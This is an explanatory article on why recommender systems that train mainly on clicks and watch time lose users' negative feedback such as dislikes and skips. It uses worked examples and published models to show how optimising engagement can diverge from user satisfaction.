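# Negative Feedback in Recommender Systems: Why Ignoring User Dissatisfaction Distorts What They Optimise

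## What does a recommender learn from, and what happens to a skip?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next video, post, song or product. Engineers log what people did with the items they saw, fit a statistical model to the log, and use the model to estimate what each person would do with items they have not yet seen. Most of the data they use from the log is engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching.

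Negative feedback is any signal from a user that an item was unwanted, from a quick skip to a formal report. Platforms collect a lot of it, but much of it never reaches the part of the system that learns, or arrives in a form that no longer marks the item as unwanted. A platform would like to know whether users are satisfied, meaning glad, by their own judgement, that the system showed them an item, but logs don't record this directly. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of an influential paper by YouTube's engineers, quotes them as saying "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". The engineers modelled noisy behavioural signals instead. Clicks and watch time are proxies, measurable signals that stand in for what the platform wants to know. What a recommender trained on them optimises therefore depends on which behaviour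 the proxies include.

### Two stages, labels and features

A catalogue of millions of items is too big for a detailed model to examine each time someone opens an app, so large platforms split the work into two stages. At the retrieval stage, a fast, coarse model picks hundreds of candidates from the whole catalogue. At the ranking stage, a slower model with far more information about the user and each candidate orders them for display. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described YouTube's system along these lines, and this division is still in use. The notes to the code for X's For You feed (X, 2026) describe a retrieval model that searches the global pool of posts and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, that ranks the results.

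*Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) describes a common design for the retrieval model. One half turns the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns each item into a vector of the same length. The model scores an item for a user by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The system then retrieves the highest-scoring items to recommend.

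Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its predictions fit the log better. An algorithm changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, or training objective, which is a single number measuring how badly the predictions fit. Each training example has a label, which the model has to predict, and input features, which it may use to make the prediction. If the task is to predict whether a user will finish a video, the label is whether they finished it, and the features could include the user's last fifty views and the length of the video. A dislike can serve as a feature, one more fact about the user's past that may or may not affect the predictions, or as a label, in which case errors in predicting it count towards the loss that training reduces.

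### From a report to a skip

Explicit negative feedback is deliberate rejection, such as a dislike, a tap on "not interested", a dismissal, a mute, a block or a report. *CoNRec* (2026), a paper that uses language models to predict which items people will reject, lists Taobao, Pinduoduo, TikTok Shop, YouTube and TikTok among the services with dislike buttons. Implicit negative feedback is behaviour that engineers interpret as rejection, such as a skip, a fast scroll or a video abandoned early. But a skip may instead reflect fatigue or a poor fit with the moment, as *GISTBench* (2026) points out.

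The table below lists signals roughly from strongest to weakest. The order among the explicit signals is a matter of judgement, because a dislike clicked in anger can express more dissatisfaction than a casual mute.

| Signal | Kind | What the user rejects | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Explicit | Content that, in the user's view, should not be on the platform | Rare |
| Block or mute | Explicit | An account, or a word or phrase | Rare |
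| "Not interested" or dismissal | Explicit | This item, and perhaps its topic | Rare |
| Dislike | Explicit | This item | Rare |
| Video abandoned early | Implicit | The rest of this item | Common |
| Skip or fast scroll | Implicit | This item, at this moment | Common |

Explicit signals such as likes and dislikes are rare. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month log from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social media company. The log contains 40.8 billion instances of a user being shown a clip, 1.17 billion likes and 11.9 million dislikes. For each of the ten million users, that averages about 4,100 videos, 117 likes and just over one dislike.

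Facebook found a similar imbalance in a 2022 analysis, in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the figure in its account of a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. Most of the platforms estimated that at most a few per cent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. That estimate rests on what participants told each other, and the public figures printed beside it are mixed. Researchers estimate that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opt out of the algorithmic feed. When Meta let people choose whether to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but that setting concerns display and has little to do with ranking.

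Most people who use the buttons use them sparingly. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29% of users pressed "report" or "do not recommend" at least once, and six in ten of those users flagged fewer than one in a thousand videos they saw. De Toni and colleagues suggest that one reason is that flagging a video took several taps. Design seems to affect these numbers considerably. Some platforms at the workshop prompt people to use the controls or put a control on every item, and one of them reported that this raised participation as much as tenfold. A low count of dislikes is therefore poor evidence that few people were displeased.

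Skips are plentiful by comparison. *Beyond Positive Signals* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, divided user histories into positive actions, such as clicks and completed videos, and implicit negatives, such as skips and videos barely watched. Implicit negatives outnumbered positive actions in all three datasets. Positive actions made up 7.4% of behaviour in KuaiRec, 37.9% in KuaiRand and 6.3% in TAAC. KuaiRec and KuaiRand come from the same app, so the gap between them probably reflects how researchers collected the data and separated watching from skipping as much as how much people liked what they saw.

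An unobserved item has no recorded interaction from the user. VK's ten million users and 19.6 million videos make about 196 trillion possible user-video pairs, and the log covers 0.02% of them. For nearly all the other pairs, nobody knows what the user would have thought of the video. *CoNRec* notes that when people do see an item, the absence of a positive response usually means indifference and only sometimes dislike.

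### One step of ordinary training

In an example session on a short-video app, a user clicks on a cooking clip, skips a football clip after a second and presses dislike on a prank clip. The catalogue also contains a chess clip that the system has never shown this user.

The usual way to train a retrieval model on this session starts from the cooking clip alone. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, who worked on a Google short-form content platform with billions of users, describe it. Each positive interaction becomes a training example, with the item as its label. The model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and has them add up to one:

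p(i) = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the score of item i for this user, and the sum runs over every item in the catalogue. The softmax cross-entropy loss is −ln p(i) for the item that the user clicked. Raising the clicked item's score lowers the loss, and so does lowering any other item's score, because every item's score contributes to the sum.

A catalogue of just the cooking, prank and chess clips, each with a score of 0, is enough to show what this does to the disliked clip. Each clip has a probability of 1/3, and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each score changes. For softmax cross-entropy, it equals the item's probability, minus 1 if the item was clicked. Training subtracts from each score its gradient times a step size, which is 0.3 in the table.

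| Clip | What happened | Gradient on the score | Score after the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Clicked | −2/3 | +0.2 | 0.40 |
| Prank | Disliked | +1/3 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| Chess | Never shown | +1/3 | −0.1 | 0.30 |

The disliked prank clip and the never-shown chess clip go down by exactly the same amount. Removing the dislike from the log would not change any number in the table. The skipped football clip would also have gone down by the same amount as these two if the example had included it.

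In practice, scores differ between items. The downward push on an item that the user did not click equals the item's current probability, so high-scoring items fall faster, and an item that the system chose to show probably had a high score. If the prank clip starts with a score of 1 instead of 0, its gradient is about 0.58, against 0.21 for the chess clip. A clip with a score of 1 that the user had never seen would get the same 0.58, so the larger push is not a response to the dislike. The click on the cooking clip caused all the movement. If the user had disliked the prank clip and closed the app, the session would have had no positive interaction and so produced no training example, and the prank clip would have kept its score.

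Large catalogues weaken the push further. Summing over millions of items at every step takes too much computation, so engineers usually draw a small random set of items, called sampled negatives, and treat those as the unwanted ones. Rendle gives the standard correction, which divides each drawn item's term in the sum by the number of draws times the item's chance of being drawn. In the three-clip case, if the system makes one draw with even odds between prank and chess and gets chess, the correction doubles the weight of the chess clip. The gradients are then −2/3 for cooking, +2/3 for chess and zero for the prank clip, so the prank clip does not move. This evens out over many draws when there are only two candidates, but with millions, a disliked item will be outside the sample in almost every step.

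Engineers often sample negative examples in proportion to item popularity, or reuse items that other users clicked in the same training batch. Neither method uses information about what the user disliked. The standard Bayesian Personalized Ranking loss also doesn't use this information, because it compares a clicked item with one sampled from the items the user hasn't clicked.

### Ways to lose a rejection

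Perhaps the most common way for a recommender to lose negative feedback is to group the rejected item with the unobserved ones, as happened with the prank clip. In the VK data, dislikes make up only about six in every hundred million possible user-video pairs, so they all but disappear among the unobserved pairs. This can happen even when dislikes are handled carefully. In one analysis, Poslavsky and colleagues count a video as a positive only if the user did something positive, such as liking it, and did not dislike it. But they then apply a form of matrix factorisation that, in its standard form, gives every pair outside the positive set the same label of zero and the same small weight. A disliked video is therefore treated the same as one the user never saw.

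Researchers sometimes remove rejections from the data before training starts. In *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) use four public datasets of ratings for films, businesses and beauty products. They convert the ratings into yes-or-no interactions by excluding everything below half of the highest rating. On a five-star scale, that removes the one-star and two-star ratings, the clearest statements of dislike in the data. A film that someone watched and hated then has no recorded interaction, and the sampler may draw it as a negative on the same terms as a film the person has never heard of. Chen and colleagues wanted to find unobserved items that users had probably seen and passed over, and the excluded ratings contained some of that information. They excluded them to study the case where only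 positive signals exist, but experiments of this type cannot show how useful the low ratings would have been. Wang and colleagues mention a similar rule of thumb in live systems, which is to delete disliked items from the history that the model reads.

A system can also use a rejection as an input feature but never as a label. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a design from Meta. The retrieval model takes the user's history as a sequence of items, each paired with what the user did with it, including skips. At each position, the model has to predict the next item only if the user responded to that item positively. If the response was negative, the label is undefined and the position adds nothing to the loss. The football clip therefore stays in the input as part of the user's history. The model may learn from the data to use the skip when predicting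 what the user will enjoy next, but no term in the loss lowers the clip's own probability because of the skip. Meta's ranking model instead predicts the action itself, so a skip is a label like any other.

Cheng and colleagues describe models that predict clicks from a history of only positive actions, a practice they say the field takes for granted. Such a model trains on skipped items as examples of no click, but the history it uses for today's prediction omits yesterday's skips. The models that Meta and Google have published are exceptions, since their histories include negative actions.

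Reinforcement learning offers another way to use negative feedback. In REINFORCE, a standard method, each item shown contributes a term equal to the logarithm of its probability multiplied by a reward. If a click earns 1 and a skip or dislike earns 0, the rejected item's term and gradient are zero whatever its probability, so the rejection has no effect of its own. The item's probability falls only when those of other items rise. Designers can avoid this by first subtracting the average reward, which turns a zero into a negative number. They can also assign a negative reward directly, but Wang and colleagues warn that the gradient may then grow out of control when the item's probability is already close to zero, a risk that a zero reward avoids.

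The remaining option is to handle negative feedback after retrieval. On X, a filter removes posts that contain muted words or come from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A ranking model, which uses negative feedback as a label, then estimates the chance that the user will mark each remaining post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. But the filter covers only listed accounts and words, and the model scores only posts that retrieval has already fetched. Someone who blocks one prank channel may still get candidates from a dozen similar ones, which take the place of other posts. Wang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Google, where ranking models and hand-written rules deal with negative feedback after retrieval, and they worry that some unwanted items will still reach users.

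Ranking models generally keep more of the signal than retrieval models because, as Rendle explains, they can train on items that people saw, so nobody has to invent labels for the rest of the catalogue. YouTube's 2016 ranking model counted a video as a negative example if it showed the video and the user did not click. This label did not distinguish videos the user had overlooked from videos the user strongly disliked.

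### Watched to the end, then disliked

In all these cases the rejection has little or no effect on training, but a rejection can also be counted as approval. Suppose the user watches the prank clip to the end, with growing irritation, and then presses dislike. In 2016 YouTube trained its retrieval model on watches and counted a completed video as a positive example, according to its engineers' paper. Under that rule the prank clip becomes a positive label despite the dislike. In the three-clip arithmetic its gradient is now −2/3, so training raises its score. The ranking model of the time would have compounded the error, because it gave clicked videos more weight the longer people watched them. YouTube has since added predicted survey answers to its ranking, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the 2016 rules do not describe the present system, but many others copied that way of building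 recommenders.

Simple rules of this sort are still in use. One baseline that Poslavsky and colleagues run on the VK data counts any video watched for more than ten seconds as a positive, even if the user then dislikes it.

The Kuaishou logs suggest that such cases are not isolated. De Toni and colleagues compared how much of each video people watched, and the distribution looked the same for videos that users flagged as for the others, with one peak near zero and another near full length. When users saw a video twice and flagged it only the second time, their average watching time rose from half a second to almost eleven seconds, and about a quarter of the second viewings lasted more than ten seconds. De Toni and colleagues think that people may have been taking a proper look before they complained, but this is a guess, and these videos are an unusual group that makes up well under 1% of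 those that users saw twice. Even so, a system that treats watching time as approval would have counted many of these flagged viewings as successes.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the situation with simulated users who watched an item for a long time and, in one of two versions, also disliked it. A retrieval model trained without dislike signals recommended just as many similar items in either version, because the histories it received were identical.

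### Why engineers trained on positives

Given all this, training on positive signals alone may look careless. It had sensible reasons behind it, and some of them still hold.

Positive signals carry more usable information than negative ones. In a catalogue of a million items, a click identifies one the user wants, while a dislike rules out one and leaves 999,999. Rendle observes that positive examples are usually informative and assumed negatives give weaker feedback, so engineers commonly give the negatives less weight. Most negatives drawn at random are also items the user would obviously never choose, so the model already scores them low and learns little from them.

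The shortage of explicit negatives is itself a problem. In 2016 YouTube had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and surveys, but its engineers trained on watches because the log held orders of magnitude more of them. They wanted to recommend obscure videos as well as popular ones, and the obscure ones had almost no explicit feedback. The same difficulty appears ten years later in the VK data, which has about 60 likes per video and 0.6 dislikes. At least 39% of the videos therefore have no dislikes, and the share is probably far higher because activity on the service is so uneven. For those videos, a model has no examples from which to learn who dislikes them. *CoNRec* adds that the few dislikes in a long, almost entirely positive history tend to have little influence on a model.

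Skips are plentiful, but their quality as data is a problem. Cheng and colleagues, who want to include skips in user histories, give a fair account of why the field left them out. Researchers saw clicks as clear evidence of interest and skips as ambiguous, and thought modelling skips would bring too little benefit for the effort. Meanwhile, longer histories of positive actions kept producing measurable gains, so researchers focused on those.

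Skips are also technically harder to use than clicks, because a skipped football clip has the same item vector as a clicked one. YouTube's 2016 model summarised a user's viewing by averaging the vectors of the videos watched. Simply adding skipped videos to that average would have pulled the user's profile towards the videos they skipped. Engineers have to mark negative actions to separate them from positive ones, and for years it was easier to leave the negative ones out.

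Chen and colleagues open their paper with the field's conventional description of recommenders as systems that observe only positive interactions. That was a reasonable account of a shop that recorded only purchases, but it fits a short-video app badly, because the app shows one clip at a time and logs to the second when the user leaves. Cheng and colleagues also think that the old trade-off has shifted, because the gains from longer positive histories are shrinking. A user's record of clicks and completed videos grows only when the user engages, while the record of skips grows with every session.

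## Why would leaving out dissatisfaction distort the objective?

Leaving out a user's rejection of an item matters only if including it would have changed how the platform ranked items. The argument that it would has four premises, and people tend not to state the last one.

Premise 1: The system orders items by a proxy built from positive actions, such as clicks and watch time.

Premise 2: Some items draw those actions from people who then regret having seen them.

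Premise 3: Positive actions alone cannot separate these items from the ones people were glad to see.

Premise 4: Regretted items sometimes draw more positive actions than the welcome items they compete with.

A recommender system that gets better at maximising a proxy that leaves out dissatisfaction will sometimes rank items users regret above items they welcome. The record of those exposures will then become part of its next training data.

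Without the fourth premise, the system would be unable to avoid regretted items, but it would have no tendency to favour them.

The first premise is a simplification that fits retrieval models trained only on clicks better than ranking formulas, many of which lower an item's score for a predicted dislike. The second is easy to believe. People reply to posts out of anger, click to find out what something is and watch addictive videos out of temptation, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. As for the third, the Kuaishou users watched the videos they flagged for about as long as they watched other videos.

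### Two items and a thousand viewers

Suppose 10% of the people who see item A click on it, and 20% of those who click regret it. Suppose also that 12% of the people who see item B click on it, and 60% of those who click regret it.

| Out of 1,000 viewers | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 100 | 120 |
| Click and are glad | 80 | 48 |
| Click and regret it | 20 | 72 |
| Glad minus regretful | +60 | −24 |

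Ranking by clicks puts B first, with a click rate of 12% against 10% for A. Subtracting the number of regretful viewers from the number of glad ones, then dividing by everyone who saw the item, gives +0.06 for A and −0.024 for B. This measure puts A first and suggests that the platform should not show B at all. A more accurate click model would not help, because the click rates are already exact.

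The calculation gives a regretful viewer the same weight as a glad one, which is debatable. But A has more glad viewers and fewer regretful ones than B, so it comes out ahead even if regret counts for very little. Only the conclusion that B does net harm depends on the weight, and it holds as long as a regretful viewer counts for more than two thirds of a glad one.

Few of the regretful viewers would press dislike. If 2% of them did, A would collect 40 dislikes per 100,000 viewers and B would collect 144. Those counts are small beside 10,000 and 12,000 clicks, but they would correctly show that more viewers regretted B.

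A low positive score already demotes items that people ignore. If nobody opens a prank clip, its predicted click rate falls without anyone having to complain. But B has a high score, and viewers are dissatisfied with it only after they click. Low scores also don't distinguish items that people ignore from items that offend them. If 5% of viewers click on each of two items, and the other 95% ignore one and find the other offensive, the two get the same score.

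Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues ran into this second problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*. They built a system that infers which kinds of feedback indicate satisfaction, on the assumption that most people are indifferent to most items. Their first version allowed for two states, satisfied and not satisfied, and treated feedback that depended strongly on the item as a sign of satisfaction. Dislikes also depend strongly on the item, so the system sometimes optimised for them. On several days of data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, it produced about 34% more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the existing system.

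They then added a third state for dissatisfaction and specified that a dislike belonged to it. Estimated clicks rose to 7% above the existing system's, and estimated likes to 3% above. Estimated dislikes were also 7% higher, with a confidence interval from 25% fewer to 27% more, so this version avoided the first one's clear increase in dislikes but did not show a reduction relative to the existing system. The result does not fully carry over to ordinary click models, which would not treat a dislike as a success. It does show that "not satisfied" is too coarse a category for a system that has to learn what people's reactions mean.

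### When clicks are enough

Ignoring negative feedback is harmless if satisfaction always rises with the probability of engagement. Suppose a user engages with an item with probability p and gets satisfaction s from it. If s = g(p) for every candidate, where g is always increasing, then sorting by p gives the same order as sorting by s, so the platform doesn't need to know s.

In the example, satisfaction is p(1 − 2r), where r is the share of clickers who regret the click. If r is the same for every item and below one half, ranking by clicks gives the correct order. The order also stays correct when r differs only slightly between items. B has a fifth more clicks than A, so it would still belong in first place as long as fewer than 25% of its clickers regretted it. The distortion therefore depends on how much regret varies between competing items, and a catalogue can contain a lot of regret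 and still be ranked correctly.

This condition is more demanding than a positive correlation. Satisfaction could rise with engagement across 99% of a catalogue and fall in the top 1%, and the overall correlation would still be positive. But users mostly see the top of the ranking, where the relationship fails. A platform also can't easily check this from its own logs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if a feed already ranks by both predicted engagement and quality scores, the items people saw are a selected group, and the correlation among them can differ from the correlation across the whole catalogue.

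The condition also covers only the order of items. If every candidate would leave the user worse off, a correct ranking still puts one of them first, and click data don't indicate that showing nothing would have been better.

### What the next model learns

A recommender's choices affect the data used to train its successor. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which exposure shapes behaviour, behaviour shapes the training data, and new data reshape exposure.

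Under a simple rule, the platform starts by showing A and B equally often, then at each update divides exposure in proportion to the clicks each received in the last round. The ratio of B's exposure to A's grows by a factor of 1.2 at each update, so after ten updates B has 86% of the exposure. Clicks per thousand exposures rise from 110 to 117, which looks like progress on a dashboard. Meanwhile, the number of glad viewers minus regretful viewers falls from +18 to −12 per thousand exposures, turning negative at the sixth update.

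B led on clicks from the beginning, so the error existed before the loop amplified it. The loop made the error more harmful and reduced the evidence for A. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, points out that only recommended items get feedback. The same loop could also help correct the error. Regretful viewers rise from 46 to 65 per thousand exposures over the ten updates, so the evidence against B accumulates as B spreads, provided that some training label records it.

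Real systems do not follow this rule exactly, and the evidence from research on feedback loops is mixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users and compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at each of 90 steps. Retraining made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in utility, and the users whose behaviour the system homogenised most benefited least. But each simulated user consumes exactly one item per step, and no item has a negative value, so users cannot reject anything. The simulation therefore supports the claim that feedback loops amplify a system's tendencies, but cannot show that they amplify regret.

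The effect on diversity can also go in either direction. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, modelled periodic retraining on data from online retail and music streaming. As more people followed the recommendations, each person's consumption could become more varied, while overall demand often concentrated on popular items.

### Do choices reveal preferences?

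An economist might object that those 120 people chose to click on B, and that choices are the best evidence of what people want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, and engagement ranking depends on it.

Even if people are perfectly rational, a click reveals only what they expected, because they click before they have seen the item. They can click on a promising headline, find the article disappointing and regret the click. A dislike is also a choice, so anyone who thinks that behaviour reveals preferences has no grounds for counting the click and ignoring the dislike that followed.

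Even when users never regret a choice, a platform can learn little from it about how much they liked the item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the best option in front of them. Popular items please everyone moderately, while niche items delight a few people and disappoint the rest. When those few are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by only ever recommending popular items, because offering a niche item risks losing a click. An alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item, and drops the niche items if the user's choices count against them. For a platform that gives substantial weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.99), this policy loses 0.12% of engagement and raises user utility by 53.4%. The model is stylised and has no dislike button, and the information missing from it is how much people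 like things. But the policy works partly because it learns from what users pass over.

The problem is made worse by psychology, because people sometimes consume things they would rather not. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who judges by consumption will refill it. To separate this problem from greed, they assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay.

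Their user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and goes through a feed one item at a time. Three properties of the content decide what happens:

- Value (v) is what the reflective side gains from each item, on average, while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- Moreishness (p, now with a different meaning from before) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

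There is also W, what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes. The session has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that the impulsive side may keep the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding up the phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

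expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. Moreishness lengthens the session but lowers its utility. The next table applies the formulas with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
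| At the limit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer span instead | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

A session of six items can be worth 0 or 12 to the user, and a platform that measures session length cannot tell which. If the platform makes its content more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, engagement rises steadily until users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user exactly zero utility.

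They also prove that engagement and utility can diverge in only two ways. Either the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary with the same title, illustrates the second case, which doesn't involve temptation, with someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would solve the problem in a few minutes, but a series of confusing ones takes longer, so engagement goes up even though the person is worse off.

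The model's version of the harmlessness condition is that no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Maximising engagement then reduces the user's utility only slightly. If moreishness never exceeds α and every value lies within β of some v₀, the loss is at most 2β times the session length under the best content, plus α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α). With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and sessions of two items, the loss is at most about 0.56, compared with a utility of 4 at the starting point in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

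The paper is theoretical. Its parameters are not based on data, and the user it models has no dislike button. It proves that positive behaviour can be not enough to determine whether a user is satisfied. The proof does not establish which extra signal would be enough, but the paper proposes surveys, suggesting breaks to users, and counting how many people use the platform.

The economist's objection is still partly right. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, and they acknowledge that they chose this perspective. People can enjoy an evening of silly videos and regret it the next morning out of guilt, so regret is evidence about satisfaction that can mislead, just as a click can.

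### Would unhappy users not simply leave?

If dissatisfied users eventually quit, a platform could optimise for retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over weeks or months. Dissatisfaction would then lower the objective even if the platform didn't collect dislikes.

There is good evidence that longer tests can catch some of the harm that short tests miss. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which mainly meant weaker measures against clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. In both cases,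 a short test would have favoured the worse feed.

Retention still misses the dissatisfaction that people put up with. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user returns as long as a visit is worth anything, so retention doesn't distinguish a utility of 4 from a utility of 1. It does capture some dissatisfaction, because people differ in what else they could be doing. With the numbers in the table, content with no moreishness keeps everyone whose alternative is worth up to 3 per item, while content with moreishness of 0.75 keeps only those whose alternative is worth up to 1.2. A platform that tracked the number of users alongside session length could therefore notice that sessions were getting longer while people were leaving. But the users with the poorest alternatives would stay, and neither measure would reveal their dissatisfaction.

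The practical difficulty is probably greater. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes labels for return visits as "sparse, delayed, and only partially attributable to any recommendation". If the average VK user leaves after six months, the platform has to work out which of about 4,100 videos contributed to that departure, whereas a dislike applies to a single video.

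Platforms also cannot easily work out which ranking weights would maximise retention, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments have to be large and long, so companies can try only a few combinations of weights, and estimates from ordinary logs are confounded by unobserved differences between users. The 2026 paper's approach is to find short-term behaviour that predicts return visits, such as saving items, and reward that. This may well be a better proxy than clicks, but it is still built from positive actions, so the same argument applies.

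In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) trained recommenders in a toy society to test the effects of a retention reward. Recommenders that maximised engagement generally, though not always, left the society worse off than those given goals closer to users' interests. So retention seems best treated as a slow check on the other signals. It would eventually reflect the dissatisfaction that drives people away, but negative feedback could reveal some of it sooner.

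### What a dislike adds

Negative feedback can fix the problem only if it carries information that engagement lacks. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give a simple account of why it might. Every item has some enrichment, its real worth to the user, and some temptation, its immediate appeal. People choose what to watch based on a weighted average of the two, but rate it afterwards using a different weighted average that leans more towards enrichment.

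Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a gossip video scores 2 and 9. A user gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 when choosing and 0.8 when rating, with the remaining weight on temptation. The documentary then scores 3.8 and the gossip video 6.9 when the user chooses, but 6.8 and 3.4 when the user rates them. Choices alone would never reveal this reversal. With ratings as well, a platform can begin to work out each item's enrichment and temptation, because choices and ratings combine the two in different proportions.

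Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings lean towards enrichment, arguing that rating something usually takes more reflection than choosing it. This is plausible for a considered dislike but much less so for a skip, which can be as impulsive as a click. They also warn against recommending whatever is most enriching, and give the example of one of them renting *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returning it unwatched four months later.

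Users can also signal dislike without a button, by refusing to engage, but they may have to refuse often before the algorithm responds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to continue. Suppose that a tempting item holds the user for ten minutes on average, and a more rewarding one that the user always accepts holds them for four. An algorithm that maximises time will prefer the tempting item until the user refuses it more than 60% of the time, since 40% of ten minutes is four minutes. The user also misses whatever enjoyment the item would have brought each time they refuse it.

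Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while those who do not end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as one extra click on a button that does nothing else for the user, shortens this horizon considerably, because people can then object to an item without giving it up. The proof assumes that the algorithm makes the best use of everything it observes, so a dislike button would not shorten the horizon if the retrieval model drops dislikes before training.

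A rare signal can change how a platform interprets common ones. Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. They want to estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did, so that a platform could rank items by it instead of setting weights on clicks, replies and shares by hand. A platform cannot calculate this probability from positive behaviour alone, because it cannot tell from a log of clicks how many came from people who valued the item.

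They solve this with an anchor, a single signal whose relation to value the designer specifies in advance. On Twitter, they used clicks on "See less often" and assumed that users never click it on items they value. They applied the method to automated notifications about tweets, using three days of data from millions of users.

A simplified calculation shows how the anchor works. Suppose that 2% of people who do not value a notification press "See less often", and nobody else does. If 0.2% of the people who reply to a tweet press it, then 10% of them (0.2/2) did not value the notification and 90% did. If 0.8% of those who only click press it, then only 60% of them valued the notification. A few presses among many users are therefore enough to show that a reply is better evidence of value than a click.

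This simplification can mislead because people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding to press the button, so presses are more common among those who clicked. In a model that ignored this, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.316. When Milli and colleagues included the link between clicking and pressing, a click instead raised the probability to 0.652. The probability was 0.772 for watching a video, 0.932 for replying and 0.948 for lingering for more than twelve seconds.

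The method does not strictly require negative feedback. An explicit like could serve as the anchor if it reliably indicated value, but on Twitter people also used the favourite button to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. Premise 3 shows only that a platform needs some signal with a known relation to satisfaction, though a deliberate rejection is often the best one available.

These probabilities also depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how people behave when they do not value something, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued them. They call this a heuristic that gives a rough estimate. They judged the results by whether the ranking of the behaviours made sense, and did not compare them with survey answers or test whether people were happier with notifications chosen this way.

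## Do engagement and satisfaction come apart in practice?

Theoretical models show that engagement and satisfaction can diverge, but only data can show where they do and by how much. A direct test has to record both what users did with the items they saw and what they thought of them, either by asking users or by counting deliberate rejections. Several of the best-known results in this debate are based on other measures, usually whether the content met a platform's standard of quality or whether users kept coming back.

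### More clicks and more rejections

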